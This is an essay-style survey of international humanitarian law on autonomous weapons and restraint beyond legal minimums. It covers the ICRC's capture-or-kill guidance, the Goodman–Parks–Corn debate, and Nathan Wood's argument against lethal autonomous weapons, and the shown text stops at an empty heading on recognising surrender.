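# Restraint beyond the law in autonomous weapons: how it can be specified, verified and kept

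## What the law of war requires and where extra restraint begins

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, sets minimum standards for conduct in armed conflict. Armed forces often order their members to use less force than it allows, and individual soldiers sometimes hold their fire when both the law and their orders would let them shoot. Restraint beyond the law is any limit on force stricter than IHL clearly requires. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it, so any such restraint must be set beforehand, in the software or in the instructions to the people who launch it. Whether anyone can do that reliably is an open question.

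### The basic rules

The most detailed rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty, contains many of the same rules, though its limits are less certain. At a roundtable of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), a speaker from the Israeli military, talking in a personal capacity, accepted that custom requires some precautions in attack but said that states disagree about their exact scope.

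The starting point is the rule of distinction in Article 48, which obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians except while they take a direct part in hostilities. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

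A tank meets the first part of that test by its nature, but most other things meet it only for a while. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target (a person or object that IHL permits a party to attack) during that use and becomes a civilian object again afterwards.

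Proportionality limits harm to civilians near a lawful target. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack that kills civilians can therefore be lawful. The Protocol gives no numerical limit or formula for weighing lives against military advantage, and the test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand rather than the outcome. States differ over whether to assess the advantage from the attack as a whole or from each separate strike. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several others assess it from the whole attack. A loose reading of that position could justify a lot of civilian harm, and the ICRC insists that even an "attack as a whole" must be a finite event with defined limits.

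Article 57, on precautions in attack, sets out steps for applying these prohibitions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets would bring a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. How much they must do depends largely on what is "feasible", which the ICRC takes to mean practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. A headquarters with a surveillance drone and an hour to spare must therefore do more to verify a target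 than a platoon under fire.

Article 41 protects enemy fighters who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. It covers anyone who is in the enemy's power, who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who cannot defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. The protection lapses if the person commits a hostile act or tries to escape. It applies when the attacker recognises the person's condition or should have recognised it. Recognition can be hard, and states disagree even about what a white flag means. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among those that read it as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate.

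### What attackers owe to civilians and what they owe to fighters

Article 57 already obliges attackers to choose, as far as is feasible, the means that will do civilians the least harm. The article imposes no such duty towards enemy fighters, because the harm it requires attackers to minimise is "incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians and damage to civilian objects".

Suppose an enemy rifleman is alone in a hut, armed and not surrendering, with no civilians for miles. Article 57 gives the attacker no reason to prefer a raid to a bomb. If a family were in the next room, the attacker would have to consider whether a smaller bomb, a different angle or a few hours' wait would spare them, and would have to call off the attack if the expected harm to them was excessive. The rifleman might live longer as a result, but that would be incidental, because these added duties are all owed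 to the family.

Fighters have some protection even while they are still fighting. Article 35 bans weapons and methods of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, and Article 40 bans ordering that there shall be no survivors. Under Article 42, someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress and lands in enemy territory must get a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless they are apparently engaging in a hostile act.

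Lawyers dispute whether the law contains a more general limit, in particular a least-harmful-means rule, which would forbid attackers to kill an enemy fighter whom they could capture or wound at no added risk. Corn, Blank and colleagues (2013) reject such a rule in *Belligerent Targeting and the Invalidity of a Least Harmful Means Rule*. *When you have to shoot, shoot!* (2024) argues for giving more weight to combatants' lives, but as *lex ferenda*, the law as it ought to be. This seems to concede that present law does not clearly contain such a duty.

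Extra restraint therefore begins at different points for fighters and civilians. Once an attacker has spared fighters who are wounded or have surrendered, and has obeyed the bans on certain weapons, almost any further mercy toward fighters goes beyond what the law clearly requires. The line is much harder to find for civilians, because what counts as a "feasible" precaution or "excessive" harm depends on the circumstances. An order to wait until a family has left a hut might go beyond the law, but Article 57 might require it if the unit is in a position to wait.

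### A permission to attack

IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, so forces may do less than the law allows. Article 43 gives combatants "the right to participate directly in hostilities", and the holder of a right may decline to use it. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives but does not require anyone to attack every objective that qualifies. *Sources, Scope and Application of the Law on Legitimate Targets* explains that IHL determines who and what has protection, and lawful targets are identified by contrast. A soldier who spares a lawful target does not break the law of war by doing so, but may be disobeying an order and may answer for it under national military law.

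The ICRC (2001) opened an introduction to IHL with a passage by Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist. In it, Grotius takes back most of the privileges he had seemed to grant to those who wage war. He observes that people call many things in war lawful because they go unpunished.

A force that holds back from killing must still follow the other rules. A raid to capture a fighter in a crowded street may endanger more bystanders than a single well-aimed shot would, and Article 57 applies equally to both.

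### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

The ICRC defines autonomous weapon systems as those that "select and engage" targets "without human intervention", where engaging a target means applying force to it. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors detect features such as heat, shape, speed or a radar signal, and it fires when the readings match a target profile, a generalised description of a type of target. The user does not choose the particular object that triggers the weapon and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike.

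This definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence. It covers the close-in weapon systems that navies have used for years, which are rapid-firing guns that detect incoming missiles and shoot them down, usually supervised by an operator who can stop them. It also covers landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons. It does not cover a drone that only navigates by itself or locks on to a target that a person has already chosen.

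A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or attacks to people, who then decide. One example is the Gospel, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza to recommend buildings and other structures for attack. Such a system differs from an autonomous weapon in that a person makes the last selection before force is used. The difference is fairly formal, because a person who approves each recommendation after looking at it for a few seconds is still, by definition, the one deciding.

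The ICRC's wording is close to what Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. They count the US Department of Defense among those who share it, and the department's definition expressly includes weapons that operators can step in to stop. Lundgren and Wood consider the view too broad for most purposes because it groups decades-old missile interceptors with the newest drones. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text adds that the engagement must result in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this narrows the definition very little, because falling debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people. There is still no treaty, but AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) described the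 outcome of the November meeting in Geneva as a path towards an agreement.

Autonomy makes the ordinary rules harder to apply, mainly because the user has to make the legal judgement earlier. A soldier with a rifle can judge the target when firing, but the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge at activation. The ICRC argues that this judgement must cover every strike that could follow, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. This is hardest when the targets are people, because a person's status can change within seconds. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look much like one about to aim it.

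Without a limit on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets, its user may be unable to make the judgement that the law requires, so a limit that seems to be extra restraint may be needed for legal compliance. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, trace much of the disagreement among states to two readings of IHL. On the first reading, IHL regulates effects, and an army may use any mixture of people and machines so long as the results are lawful. On the second, it also requires people to make the evaluations. A government that holds the first reading would therefore regard an order that a person must approve each strike as extra restraint, while a government that holds the second might regard it as legal compliance. The ICRC derives most of its proposed limits from existing rules, but writes in its *Working Paper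 Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that a treaty should go beyond those rules where necessary.

### Where extra restraint can sit

Restraint beyond the law can come from rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when, where, against whom and how it may use force. US Army and Marine Corps doctrine, in *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, requires troops to obey the law of armed conflict and any further restrictions in those rules.

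Restraint can also be built into a weapon's design. An engineer can restrict the target profile to radars, cap the number of strikes, set a boundary and a time limit, or have the weapon disable itself once its strikes or time run out. Such limits can become law when enough states write them into a treaty. According to the ICRC, states agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts weapons from its ban if they meet conditions that include carrying fewer than ten submunitions, each with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features.

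The remaining place for extra restraint is the choice of the person firing, who may spare a lawful target for reasons that no order mentions. Autonomy limits this kind of restraint the most. Whoever activates the weapon can decline to do so, and a supervisor may be able to call off a strike, but if nobody is watching at the moment of attack, nobody can reconsider. In that case, any restraint beyond the law has to come from the orders or the design.

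### Three questions for any limit

The law of war's standards are difficult to put into code, and the ICRC maintains that judgements about who is a civilian or a combatant are hard to reduce to a formula. A stricter rule can be easier to write. "Never fire at a person" requires less interpretation than "never fire at a person who is surrendering", although the machine must still tell people from objects. But a force that adopts the stricter rule gives up attacks that the law would have allowed.

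Verification means showing by proof, test or monitoring that a system meets its specification. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Because that review covers only legality, a weapon could pass it and still breach a stricter national limit. Whoever imposed the extra restraint is therefore left to check it, and may have little reason to publish the results.

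Extra restraint has weaker support than legal limits when an army is losing, short of time, or facing an enemy who has learned the rule and exploits it. Boulanin and colleagues treat the use of a weapon as lawful only if investigators can trace its effects back to the people responsible, so that someone can answer for a violation. A soldier who breaks the rules of engagement by shooting a lawful target has disobeyed an order but normally hasn't committed a war crime, and the authority that issued the order can relax it overnight. Limits in software last until someone with access rewrites them or an operator uses an override, which is the power to make a system fire or hold fire contrary to its own result.

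## The dispute over whether soldiers must capture or wound before they kill

In May 2009 the ICRC published its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, a non-binding document on when civilians who join in the fighting lose their protection from attack. Most of it is about who is a lawful target, but Section IX, on how much force an attacker may use against a lawful target, started the modern argument over the least-harmful-means rule. An army that orders its soldiers to capture enemies where they safely can is showing restraint beyond the law only if that rule is not already law.

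### Section IX and Pictet's maxim

Under Section IX, force against a lawful target "must not exceed what is actually necessary to accomplish a legitimate military purpose" in the circumstances. The ICRC concedes that no treaty article states this rule outright. Treaties ban particular weapons and methods, but they do not otherwise expressly regulate the kind and degree of force that attackers may use against lawful targets, who have no protection from attack. In the ICRC's view, this lack of protection is not a right to kill them without further thought, but the absence of an unlimited right to kill does not create a duty to capture in all circumstances either.

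The ICRC fills the gap with two general principles. Military necessity, as the British manual of 2004 defines it, permits only the force required to make the enemy submit as early as possible and with the least expenditure of life and resources. Humanity forbids suffering, injury and destruction that serve no legitimate military purpose. The ICRC argues that together these principles limit an attacker to what the situation requires, even where the treaties do not prohibit more.

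The idea goes back to Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, who wrote that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture or kill one they can stop by wounding, and that they must choose the lesser evil when two means bring the same military advantage. The ICRC reads this maxim narrowly, accepting that attackers need not take extra risks, for themselves or for civilians, to capture an armed enemy. It also reports that the experts it consulted generally agreed the maxim is unlikely to work in large battles. Section IX matters most where a force already controls the ground and is looking for particular people, in conditions closer to policing.

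One of the ICRC's examples is an insurgent commander who leaves his weapons and uniform behind to visit relatives in government-held territory. He is a lawful target throughout the visit, but the police may well be able to arrest him. Another example is a crowd of unarmed civilians who deliberately block a bridge to stop troops from pursuing insurgents. The ICRC thinks the civilians would probably be taking a direct part in hostilities, which would make them all lawful targets, but troops could usually clear the bridge without attacking anyone.

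### Objections from the experts

The Guidance came out of meetings that the ICRC held with outside experts between 2003 and 2008. Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, presented one of the main background papers. Schmitt (2010), in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, recalls withdrawing his name after reading the final draft. Others did the same, and the ICRC took the unusual step of publishing the Guidance without naming any participants. Fenrick (2010), in *ICRC Guidance on Direct Participation in Hostilities*, says the discussions were contentious and reached no consensus.

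W. Hays Parks, a US colonel and law-of-war specialist who also withdrew, wrote the most influential rebuttal, subtitled *No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect*. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, summarises it in the Lieber Institute's *Hays Parks and Direct Participation in Hostilities*. Parks defended the view that the rules on lawful targets already take account of military necessity. Once attackers know that someone is an enemy combatant, or a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, they need not assess military necessity again. Parks also saw the influence of human rights law and police rules in Section IX. He regarded the law of war as the specialised law for attacks in armed conflict, excluding rules from other bodies of law about whom a force may target.

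Some of the scholarship behind Section IX had relied on the test of definite military advantage in Article 52 of Additional Protocol I. Parks replied that the relevant sentence is expressly about objects and has no bearing on attacks against people. Watts thinks this objection had some effect, because earlier drafts of Section IX apparently cited Article 52 and the published text does not.

Parks used his knowledge of ballistics and wounds to argue against a graduated scale of force. Rifle rounds assumed to be lethal often fail to kill, so soldiers usually need overwhelming force to be sure of stopping someone, and a soldier who hesitates over a gentler option may die. This is a good argument against making soldiers shoot to wound in a firefight, but it is much weaker for the commander visiting relatives, because the police could surround him.

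### Ryan Goodman's argument from Article 35

Goodman (2013), a law professor at New York University, reached nearly the same conclusion as the ICRC in *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants*, but he relied mainly on the treaty ban on superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering. Jann Kleffner, whom Goodman lists among the critics of Section IX, had pointed out in 2012 that the ICRC did not base that section on the ban.

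Goodman claims only that IHL forbids attackers to kill an enemy fighter when killing is "manifestly unnecessary", for instance when capture would work equally well and would not endanger the attackers. He admits from the start that the Protocol contains no explicit rule for combatants like the one in Article 57 for civilians. He also admits that state practice is weak evidence, because armies that hold back may do so as a matter of policy rather than law.

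The argument begins with the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed that the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to do this. Weapons that uselessly aggravate the suffering of disabled men, or make their death inevitable, go beyond that object. Article 35(2) of the Protocol applies the idea in modern law by banning weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". Goodman treats the use of lethal force as a method of warfare and a needless death as a superfluous injury. On this reading, Article 35(2) forbids killing a fighter if capturing him would remove him from the war just as surely and put the attackers in no danger, because his death would add nothing to the military result.

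The only question under this test is whether there is any military need to kill. Goodman distinguishes it from a proportionality test, under which attackers would have to give up a small military benefit if the loss of enemy lives was out of all proportion to it. He finds some support for the stricter test, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

Much of the article covers the 1970s because critics had dismissed the maxim as one man's opinion, rejected by governments. In 1971 the ICRC told a conference of government experts that humanity prefers capture to wounding and wounding to killing. In 1973 a group made up mostly of government experts put almost the same formula in its report, in a sentence Parks later attributed to Pictet. In 1974 Hans Blix, head of Sweden's delegation, told a diplomatic committee that if two means would put an adversary hors de combat about equally well, the attacker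 must choose the less injurious one. The Swiss delegate entirely agreed. At a conference in Lucerne later that year, Australia's ambassador noted wide agreement that forces should kill as few of the enemy as possible.

Pictet also put forward his idea at Lucerne, where other experts objected that military necessity covers much more than disabling enemy soldiers, including destroying equipment, cutting supply lines and keeping one's own troops safe. Frits Kalshoven, the Dutch lawyer who was the conference's rapporteur, later observed in an essay, *The Soldier and His Golf Clubs*, that a soldier cannot carry a weapon for every situation as a golfer carries clubs. Critics cite the essay as proof that the maxim failed, but Goodman points to its ending, where Kalshoven calls the maxim untenable if taken literally but thinks it carries "full weight" for the authorities who equip armies and for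 commanders who have a choice of weapons.

This history refutes the claim that Pictet was alone in his view. It is weaker evidence that states accepted a duty to spare people, because the discussions were largely about weapons. A delegate could oppose a bullet because it caused worse wounds than necessary without agreeing that a platoon must capture a man it could shoot. Goodman acknowledges that these are different questions. The words "of a nature to cause" raise a similar problem because they fit a type of weapon or tactic better than a single decision to fire. Corn and colleagues, Goodman's main opponents, described Article 35 as aimed at weapons and "to a lesser degree" at methods of warfare. Goodman (2013), in *The Capture-or-Kill Debate #7*, replied that if the article covers methods even to a lesser degree, it covers a decision to use lethal force.

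The ICRC's official commentary on the Protocol supports him more directly. According to the commentary, attackers may kill an escaping prisoner only if they cannot stop the escape any other way. If someone who was hors de combat resumes fighting, the response should be proportional to the danger. On Article 35 itself, the commentary explains that the requirement of minimum loss of life extends to the party under attack. States did not ratify the commentary, however, and Pictet played a significant part in drafting it. Goodman answers that lawyers commonly use the ICRC's documents to interpret the text because the ICRC had prepared the draft Protocol and advised governments on its meaning.

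In Opinio Juris' *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (2013), Kevin Heller denied that Article 35(2) had anything to do with killing, arguing that injury and suffering happen to survivors. Goodman (2013), in *The Capture-or-Kill Debate #10*, answered with the French text, which has used the expression *maux superflus* since 1868. According to the legal scholar Henri Meyrowitz, that expression includes superfluous deaths, and the drafters of 1977 added "superfluous injury" to the English version to convey it. Goodman also imagined a soldier who wantonly shoots an enemy five times when he could easily have seized him. On Heller's reading, the soldier breaks the law only if the victim survives. That is hard to defend, but it shows only that the article can cover a death, and leaves open whether it obliges anyone to try capture first.

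Jens David Ohlin, a law professor at Cornell, largely agreed with Heller about the text and held that IHL contains no codified duty to attempt capture. The abstract of his paper, in International Law Reporter's *The Capture-Kill Debate* (2013), describes Goodman as defending such a duty. Goodman rejects that description because he claims only that the law sometimes forbids a needless killing. The two rules can differ in practice, since a duty to attempt capture might oblige a commander to plan a raid, while a ban on needless killing may apply only when the enemy is already within reach.

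### The separate argument from Article 41

Goodman's other argument is based on the words "in the power of an adverse Party" in Article 41. Surrender has its own sub-paragraph, so these words must cover some people who have not surrendered. Goodman also shows that the wording broadened over time. The 1929 convention on prisoners of war protected those whom the enemy had "captured", the 1949 convention protected those who had "fallen into the power" of the enemy, and the 1977 Protocol protects those who are simply in the enemy's power.

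In 1970 the UN Secretary-General suggested a ban on killing a combatant who obviously has no weapons left, whether or not he surrenders. The ICRC's 1973 draft also covered an enemy who "no longer has any means of defence". Uruguay and Venezuela wanted to delete that phrase, Spain wanted to narrow it, and the final text omits it. Goodman thinks the final text still covers such combatants, under the broader category of people in the enemy's power. The commentary supports this reading, since it counts a defenceless adversary as hors de combat "whether or not he has laid down arms". The deletion could also mean that states would not accept the phrase.

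Corn and colleagues objected in *The Capture-vs-Kill Debate #6* (2013) that the text of Article 41 does not support a least-harmful-means rule, but Goodman had not claimed that it did. Article 41 gives complete immunity from attack to people who are already helpless, and wilfully killing them is a war crime. Article 35, as he reads it, limits the force attackers may use against people who are still lawful targets, and a breach might carry no criminal liability.

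### The commander in the shower and the fighter in the well

In one of Goodman's examples, a special forces unit secures a house and finds its target, a military commander, in the shower. His back is turned and he doesn't know the soldiers are there. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the back of the head.

On the traditional view, the soldiers may lawfully kill the commander because he has not surrendered and is not wounded. On Goodman's reading of Article 35, the shot is unlawful because capture would have ended his part in the war just as well. Article 41 may also prohibit it. The commentary extends that article to cases where land forces have an adversary at their mercy through overwhelmingly superior firepower, which seems to cover a naked man with several armed soldiers behind him. But if the soldiers heard footsteps in the next room or saw a pistol on the washbasin,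 they could no longer be sure of capturing him safely, and killing him would not be manifestly unnecessary.

In another example, a platoon that has just cleared a town finds an enemy fighter at the bottom of a well. He has a handgun but no provisions and no rope. The platoon is not pressed for time. Its commander does not wait or try to coax him out, but orders the soldiers to drop three grenades down the well.

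This man can still shoot anyone who leans over the edge, so it is harder to call him defenceless under Article 41. The argument from Article 35 applies even if he is not defenceless, as long as there is a safe alternative that would achieve as much, and here the platoon could stand back and wait. In a variant, the commander says that getting the man out would be inconvenient and that the platoon should save its energy for the next day's operations. If any saving of effort counts as a military benefit, the rule forbids almost nothing, because taking prisoners nearly always takes time. Goodman suggests that the benefit may have to be a "definite military advantage", which would exclude mere convenience, but he treats this as a secondary question about how to word the rule.

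He also lists ways to make the rule more workable. It might bind only commanders and planners, not soldiers who have to decide in an instant. The law might presume that an attack on a lawful target was legal unless someone proved that the force was clearly unnecessary. Penalties might apply only to people who used excessive force on purpose. Goodman (2013), in *Goodman Responds to Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen on Capture-Instead-of-Kill*, adds that attackers would not have to exhaust every option for capture before they fired. With all these conditions, the rule would apply to very few killings, which makes it easier to accept as law but less useful as a protection.

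### Status, silence and the need for clear rules

Geoffrey Corn, Laurie Blank, Chris Jenks and Eric Jensen first answered Goodman in *Corn, Blank, Jenks, and Jensen Respond to Goodman on Capture-Instead-of-Kill* (2013), where they accused him of conflating law with policy. Three of the four had served more than twenty years in the US Army, and their full-length article draws on that experience.

The case against a duty to capture or wound first starts from status-based targeting, under which an enemy soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to an enemy force, wherever he is and whatever he is doing. The law presumes that he is a threat for as long as he is under enemy command and physically able to act. Wounds, sickness, capture or surrender can end that presumption, but it is up to him to show that he is surrendering. Corn and colleagues contrast this with human rights law, under which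 the use of force depends on the threat that an individual poses. In war, they argue, attackers use force to defeat the enemy as a body, so it doesn't matter that a commander in the shower is momentarily harmless.

Corn and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about the general principles. The ICRC treats military necessity and humanity as a further limit on what the rules allow, while Corn and colleagues think the rules already balance the two. In their account, any measure that military necessity justifies is consistent with humanity, because the law would otherwise have prohibited it already. Both sides cite the definition of necessity in the 1956 US Army field manual, so quoting that definition will not settle much.

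Their argument from silence concerns Additional Protocol I, which they call the most humanitarian treaty states have ever made on the law of war. They argue that states could have added a counterpart to Article 57 for fighters if they had wanted one, since Article 57 gave them a model for the wording. Goodman replies that treaties often state a general ban without listing everything it covers, and that a ban on superfluous injury hardly needs to mention needless killing. The silence is strong evidence against a general duty to minimise harm to fighters, but weaker evidence against his narrower claim, which relies on an article that is in the treaty.

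Corn and colleagues give most weight to the need for clear rules. US soldiers train to fire three-round bursts at the centre of the body once they have decided to attack, so that they will not hesitate. They argue that a least-harmful-means rule would complicate that training, the fighting itself and any later investigation. They add that clear rules protect soldiers morally as well as physically, because a soldier who has followed a simple rule does not have to wonder afterwards whether a less harmful choice was available.

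Goodman finds the practical objection odd, since his critics accept that the United States often prefers capture as a matter of policy, and that it applied a "feasibility of capture" test as a legal limit when targeting US citizens who belonged to Al Qaeda. This suggests that forces can work under such limits. But it answers the objection only in part, because a commander can impose a capture policy on one operation and not on the next, whereas a treaty rule would bind every unit in every battle.

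Schmitt (2013), in *Wound, capture, or kill*, takes a position between the two. He finds no duty in existing law to wound or capture, and notes that soldiers rarely get the chance to wound an enemy instead of killing him. But he would extend hors de combat status to fighters whom the attacker has "effectively captured", even if nobody has physically seized them. He expects this to lead to the same result as Goodman's view in many cases. It would probably protect the commander in the shower, but it is less likely to protect the armed man in the well, because he can still fight back.

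### The Israeli judgment of 2006

The strongest judicial support for a least-harmful-means rule comes from Israel. In December 2006 the High Court of Justice ruled on a challenge to the military's targeted killings by the Public Committee against Torture in Israel. It held that forces may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed". The military must always consider arrest, investigation and trial, but it need not attempt an arrest that would put soldiers' lives at too great a risk. It should not attempt one that would do more harm to innocent people nearby than forgoing the arrest would. The court thought that arrest might be particularly practical in occupied territory, which the army controls.

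The court asked whether the risk to soldiers is too great, which implies that they may have to accept some. Goodman regards the ICRC's version as more moderate than the court's because it doesn't require soldiers to accept any added risk.

The Israeli court classed the people in question as civilians who had joined the fighting, so it never decided whether enemy soldiers have the same protection. Corn and colleagues find the rule arguably tolerable for such civilians, because forces attack them for what they do rather than for belonging to a group. Whether the rule protects someone therefore depends largely on how they are classified. The ICRC does not count members of an armed group as civilians if they have a continuous combat function, so it might class a full-time militant as a fighter when the court would call the same person a civilian. *Totality of the Circumstances* (Krebsbach, 2017)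 contrasts the ICRC's approach to direct participation with that of the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, so these classifications also vary between governments.

### What states have accepted

Few states have adopted a least-harmful-means rule as law. The clearest example is Colombia, which according to Goodman incorporated the ICRC's Guidance directly in its conflict with an armed group. Its 2009 manual refers to unacceptable risks and to operational effectiveness. The manuals of the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland offer the ICRC only limited support. They define military necessity much as Section IX does, but a definition in an opening chapter does not require soldiers to take prisoners.

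Sparing defenceless fighters has broader support. Under a 1987 US Navy handbook, the right to attack combatants ends when they are "no longer capable of resistance", and Ecuador's manual has similar wording. Goodman cites comparable provisions in the manuals or laws of sixteen other countries, including Australia, Egypt, India and South Korea. These provisions fit his reading of Article 41, although some of their drafters may have been thinking only of the wounded.

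Neither side has systematically studied what armies do and why. Fenrick asserted that armed forces have for centuries attacked lawful targets without minimum-force rules and that states regarded this as lawful. But he conceded, in a passage that Goodman quotes, that he had not gathered the evidence. Nils Melzer, the ICRC adviser who wrote the Guidance, complained that Parks had cited no practice supporting manifestly excessive force. Orders to capture where possible are common, but US officials have described theirs as policy rather than law.

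On present evidence, more states act as though the law contains no general duty to capture or wound before killing. Goodman himself calls this the dominant view among commentators.

### Where the two sides agree

The two sides agree more about actual cases than their articles suggest. The ICRC records that nobody at its meetings claimed that attackers must take increased risks to save an enemy's life, or that they may lawfully kill someone when there is manifestly no military necessity for it. But Parks's side holds that an enemy's status is enough to establish military necessity, so the agreement on the second point may be mostly a matter of wording. Both sides accept that a fighter who surrenders or is disabled by wounds is immune from attack, and Schmitt agrees with Goodman that capture is usually preferable for operational reasons.

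Goodman and Schmitt have since written with Tess Bridgeman about the law that applied after US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's reported order to kill everyone aboard the wreckage of a vessel that US forces had struck on 2 September 2025, as the Reiss Center on Law and Security notes. The Geneva Conventions have separate rules for the shipwrecked, so that case differs from the case of the man in the shower.

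They still disagree about an uninjured enemy who has not surrendered and whom the attackers could capture without danger. Corn and colleagues would let the attackers kill him, and Schmitt would forbid it if they had effectively captured him already. Goodman would forbid it whenever killing was manifestly unnecessary, even if the enemy was still armed. The three positions differ less when capture would require a raid, because raids endanger the raiders and even the ICRC does not ask them to accept that danger. This reason is weaker if the attacker can send a machine. For most armies, an order to capture where feasible therefore goes beyond the law and a commander may lift it, but the law may already require soldiers to spare an enemy who is unarmed and cornered.

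## Whether a machine that need not protect itself may kill

Even on the ICRC's reading of the law, attackers need not take extra risks to capture an enemy alive. That exception protects soldiers' lives, and a machine has no life to lose. In *The Problem with Killer Robots* (2020), the philosopher Nathan Wood uses this difference to argue that autonomous weapons should not be lethal. He takes his premises from supporters of these weapons, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and tries to show that the features they praise are reasons against letting the machines kill.

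### The argument in five premises

1. Autonomous weapons aim better than people and judge faster, without fear or anger.
2. Losing a machine matters much less than losing a person, so the machine can move closer, wait or hold its fire at its own risk.
3. Armies win by putting enemy soldiers out of action, which does not require killing them. Machines with these abilities could nearly always disable them instead.
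4. Law and morality forbid weapons that cause harm with no military purpose, and a needless death is such a harm.
5. If killing is ever necessary, the machine can ask a person for permission.

Wood concludes that a lethal weapon that decides by itself to kill would be immoral and probably illegal. He uses "lethal" to mean designed to aim to kill. He would accept a machine that fires at the limbs or lower torso, though some of the people it hits will still die.

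Wood grants the claim about aim and judgement for the sake of argument. Anyone who denies it gives up much of the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, but not the other cases for them. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, expect armies to want such weapons because they need fewer operators, keep working when the enemy jams communications, and react faster than people can. For those purposes a machine only has to shoot about as well as a soldier, and may be unable to pick out a knee. Wood's argument has little force against someone who wants autonomous weapons for these reasons.

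### What a lost machine costs

A soldier who approaches a stranger to see whether the stranger is holding a rifle or a broom could be killed. A machine can take that risk, so its user has less excuse for shooting too soon. This argument does not depend on autonomy, because a remotely piloted drone has no life to lose either.

Wood admits in a note that losing an expensive machine may matter morally, since the money could have helped people elsewhere, but thinks this loss will arguably not outweigh the value of a life. The loss also matters militarily. A platoon that loses its only armed robot while trying to spare one man may have to clear the next house itself, exposing its soldiers to the risk the robot would have taken.

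Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts a similar point about civilians. An attacker who needs a drone intact for a later mission may be allowed to use a bomb instead, even if the bomb endangers more civilians. If a later mission can justify added danger to civilians, it can presumably justify killing a fighter. How much losing a machine matters depends on how many the force has and what they cost. Cheap machines make restraint easier. In the earlier article, Wood recommends small drones with light firearms, partly because a Hellfire missile costs about $117,000 and a rifle round costs cents.

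### Whether a machine can wound or capture

The claim that disabling works as well as killing is the weakest part of the argument. Hays Parks's objection that rifle wounds often fail to stop a man also applies when a machine is firing. Better aim puts the bullet where intended but doesn't change what it does there. A man with a shattered knee may be unable to walk but still able to shoot. Wood concedes that such a man could still help the insurgency in some ways, but considers him unlikely to go on fighting. That is plausible for the following weeks but much less so for the next ten seconds, when soldiers near the machine may still be in range.

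Leg wounds can also kill, especially if help comes late. The First Geneva Convention requires the parties to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded, though how much this demands depends on the circumstances. A machine far ahead of its own troops probably cannot bandage a man it has wounded, and if nobody comes for him, he may still die, only more slowly.

Weapons sold as non-lethal reduce the danger but don't remove it. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, prefers to call them "sub-lethal". Rubber bullets can hit the temple or the eye, gas can suffocate people with asthma, and microwave weapons can burn anyone who can't get away. Even shooting at a tank's gun may kill the crew.

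Capture is even harder. John Canning, an early participant in the US debate, described a "dream machine" that would take an enemy's rifle, saw it in half, return the pieces and wish him a nice day. Wood imagines robots dragging insurgents to the nearest police station, though he thinks this is probably decades away. A simpler machine might keep someone where he is until people arrive. That would be enough for the fighter in the well, since a machine could wait at the top for hours and its owners could accept losing it if he fired.

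The capture fails if no people arrive. Sparrow points out that soldiers who know a machine cannot take prisoners could surrender to it to avoid attack, and would be entitled to rejoin the fighting if no troops came within a reasonable time. Each side might then see every surrender to a machine as a trick, which Sparrow thinks would be disastrous.

### Recognising surrender

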